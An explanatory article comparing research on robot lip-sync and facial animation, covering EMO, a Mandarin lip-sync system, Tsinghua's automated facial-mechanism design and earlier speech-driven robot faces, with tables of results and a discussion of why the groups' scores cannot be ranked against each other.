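Stored mouth movements can still be useful. Li and colleagues' Mandarin lip-sync system blends recorded human movements and plays them on a robot mouth with 14 degrees of freedom, four more than EMO's.

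The researchers built up the method in four versions. They compared each version's jaw opening with that of people saying the same four short sentences, one of which was "Dad buys cabbage". A correlation of 1 would mean that the two jaws opened and closed together perfectly. They also measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when movements are abrupt:

| Version | Correlation with human jaw | Average jerk |
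|---|---|---|
| Fixed mouth shapes joined by straight-line movements | 0.155 | 11.63 |
| Recorded movements with abrupt changes between them | 0.443 | 20.84 |
| Recorded movements blended together | 0.489 | 11.77 |
| Blended movements, scaled by loudness and smoothed | 0.595 | 1.01 |
| Human recordings | – | 1.78 |

Replacing fixed shapes with recorded movements produced the biggest gain in correlation. The last step shows that loudness can also help, by adjusting the size of movements that already have roughly the right shape. Loudness alone is a poor guide, as Columbia's amplitude baseline shows.

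The final version moves more smoothly than the people did. Li and colleagues attribute this to tiny muscle tremors and measurement noise in the human recordings. The smoothing may also have removed some genuine fast movements, which would be a problem for a /b/.

These results also leave the lips largely untested, because the correlation covers only the jaw. A robot could score well while spreading its lips for an "oo". The correlation measures the movement the software generated, before the motors and silicone could change it, and no viewers rated the robot.

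### A face designed from one portrait

Hu and colleagues refined EMO's mouth by trial and error. In July 2026, a team led from Tsinghua University presented *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* in Sydney. The paper describes software that designs a robot's facial mechanism automatically.

The software builds a three-dimensional model of the head from a single portrait. It then adapts a standard set of linkages to fit inside, choosing rod lengths that let the face make large expressions without moving in ways a human face couldn't. Next, it checks the complete design for collisions. If two parts collide, it moves them apart or reduces how far they travel, then tries again.

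The software produced a workable design for 10 of 15 heads, in about ten minutes on average. Without the collision step, only three designs worked. For one small head, two experienced designers took an average of 22.8 hours, while the software took 11.7 minutes. Building a new robot still takes about 26 hours, mostly to print the parts and make the skin.

The resulting faces have 21 motors, not counting the neck. Their lips move up and down, and the corners of the mouth move up, down and sideways. The researchers describe no movement that pushes the lips forward, so these faces may have more trouble than EMO with "oo" and /w/.

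Their main advantage over EMO is that they can also listen. The software receives the voices of both people in a conversation and generates suitable reactions while the other person talks. The researchers say its training data included conversations on YouTube.

A hundred people rated the robots in four dialogues. The full system scored higher than versions that didn't react while listening, kept the neck still, or moved only the mouth. This suggests that better lip movement alone would leave much of a conversation with EMO unconvincing.

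The Tsinghua team also found that methods that had to draw a face and find its landmarks were slow, running at about six frames a second on the robot's own computer. The team's direct method could calculate about 2,400 sets of motor positions a second, far more than the 30 the motors received. This supports Fu and colleagues' case for skipping the video.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

Each group measured a different kind of success:

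| System | Hardware | Main measure of lip-sync | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO | 10 degrees of freedom in the mouth | Latent error | The robot's face and its target video |
| Mandarin library | 14 degrees of freedom in the mouth | Correlation | The generated jaw movement and a person's |
| Tsinghua's faces | 21 motors in the face | LSE-D and LSE-C | The robot's lips and the sound |

EMO's latent error of 0.014 can't be compared directly with the Mandarin system's correlation of 0.595, because the two measures have no common scale and the robots spoke different languages. A robot could also do well on one measure and badly on another.

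Even when papers report the same metric, comparing their scores can be misleading. *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* gives an LSE-D of 10.61 for a physical robot, where lower is better. Fu and colleagues report 9.785 for ROSE on one set of clips and 7.298 on another, but those scores are for generated videos, not their robot. They also report 6.44 for the first set without explaining the difference. A gap of one or two points between laboratories is therefore weak evidence that one robot lip-syncs better than another.

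### Was EMO the first?

Columbia Engineering presented EMO as the first robot that could learn to move its lips when speaking or singing, and said that even the most advanced humanoids make "little more than muppet mouth gestures".

Robots with more elaborate lip movements existed long before EMO. *eBear* (2015) describes a bear-like robot that closed its lips for /b/, /m/ and /p/, and twelve people rated how realistic its speech looked. But its mouth followed hand-written rules, as Euclid's did, so neither robot contradicts a claim about learning.

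*Driving Animatronic Robot Facial Expression From Speech* (Li, Li and Liu, 2024) describes a baby-like silicone face from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence that moves in time with speech. The researchers trained a neural network on three-dimensional scans of people speaking English. The scans total about half an hour and cover 12 speakers, two of whom they kept for testing. The network uses the sound of a voice to predict the strength of 51 basic facial movements, such as opening the jaw or smiling. A simulation of the robot then calculates the motor positions. The system runs in real time. Its steel cables can push the skin as well as pull it.

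Twelve people compared the network's movements with movements taken from real speakers. They preferred the real movements in 45.0% of tests, the network's in 29.2%, and found the two similar in the rest. That is a good result for the network, but the participants watched plain computer animations, not the physical robot. The robot was less accurate. When it held a single position, its typical error around the mouth was 3.76 millimetres, and closing the mouth produced the largest error in that area. An error of that size could leave a visible gap between the lips during a /b/.

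Still, this physical face moved its lips to match speech, using movements learned from people, almost two years before the Columbia announcement. Hu and colleagues don't cite the earlier work. Li, Li and Liu made a similar claim, calling their work the "first principled approach" to generating a robot's expressions from speech.

Engineers in Beijing defined how each basic human movement should look on their robot and built the simulation that converted it into motor positions. EMO learned the link between its appearance and its motors from pictures of itself. The Columbia lab's earlier robot, Eva, learned its expressions in a similar way but didn't speak.

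Like EMO, Morpheus learned about its own face from random movements and generated expressions from speech. Its developers described it in July 2025, and the Columbia team had submitted its paper that March, so the two groups were probably working at the same time. *SingingBot*, which deals with singing, appeared in the same month as the published EMO study.

The way EMO learns to speak seems to be new. The team drew the speech movements directly onto the robot's own face and trained a controller to reproduce them with its silicone lips, so nobody had to define which robot movement corresponds to each human one. The team also tested EMO in 11 languages and with 1,300 viewers, a much larger evaluation than the one in Beijing.
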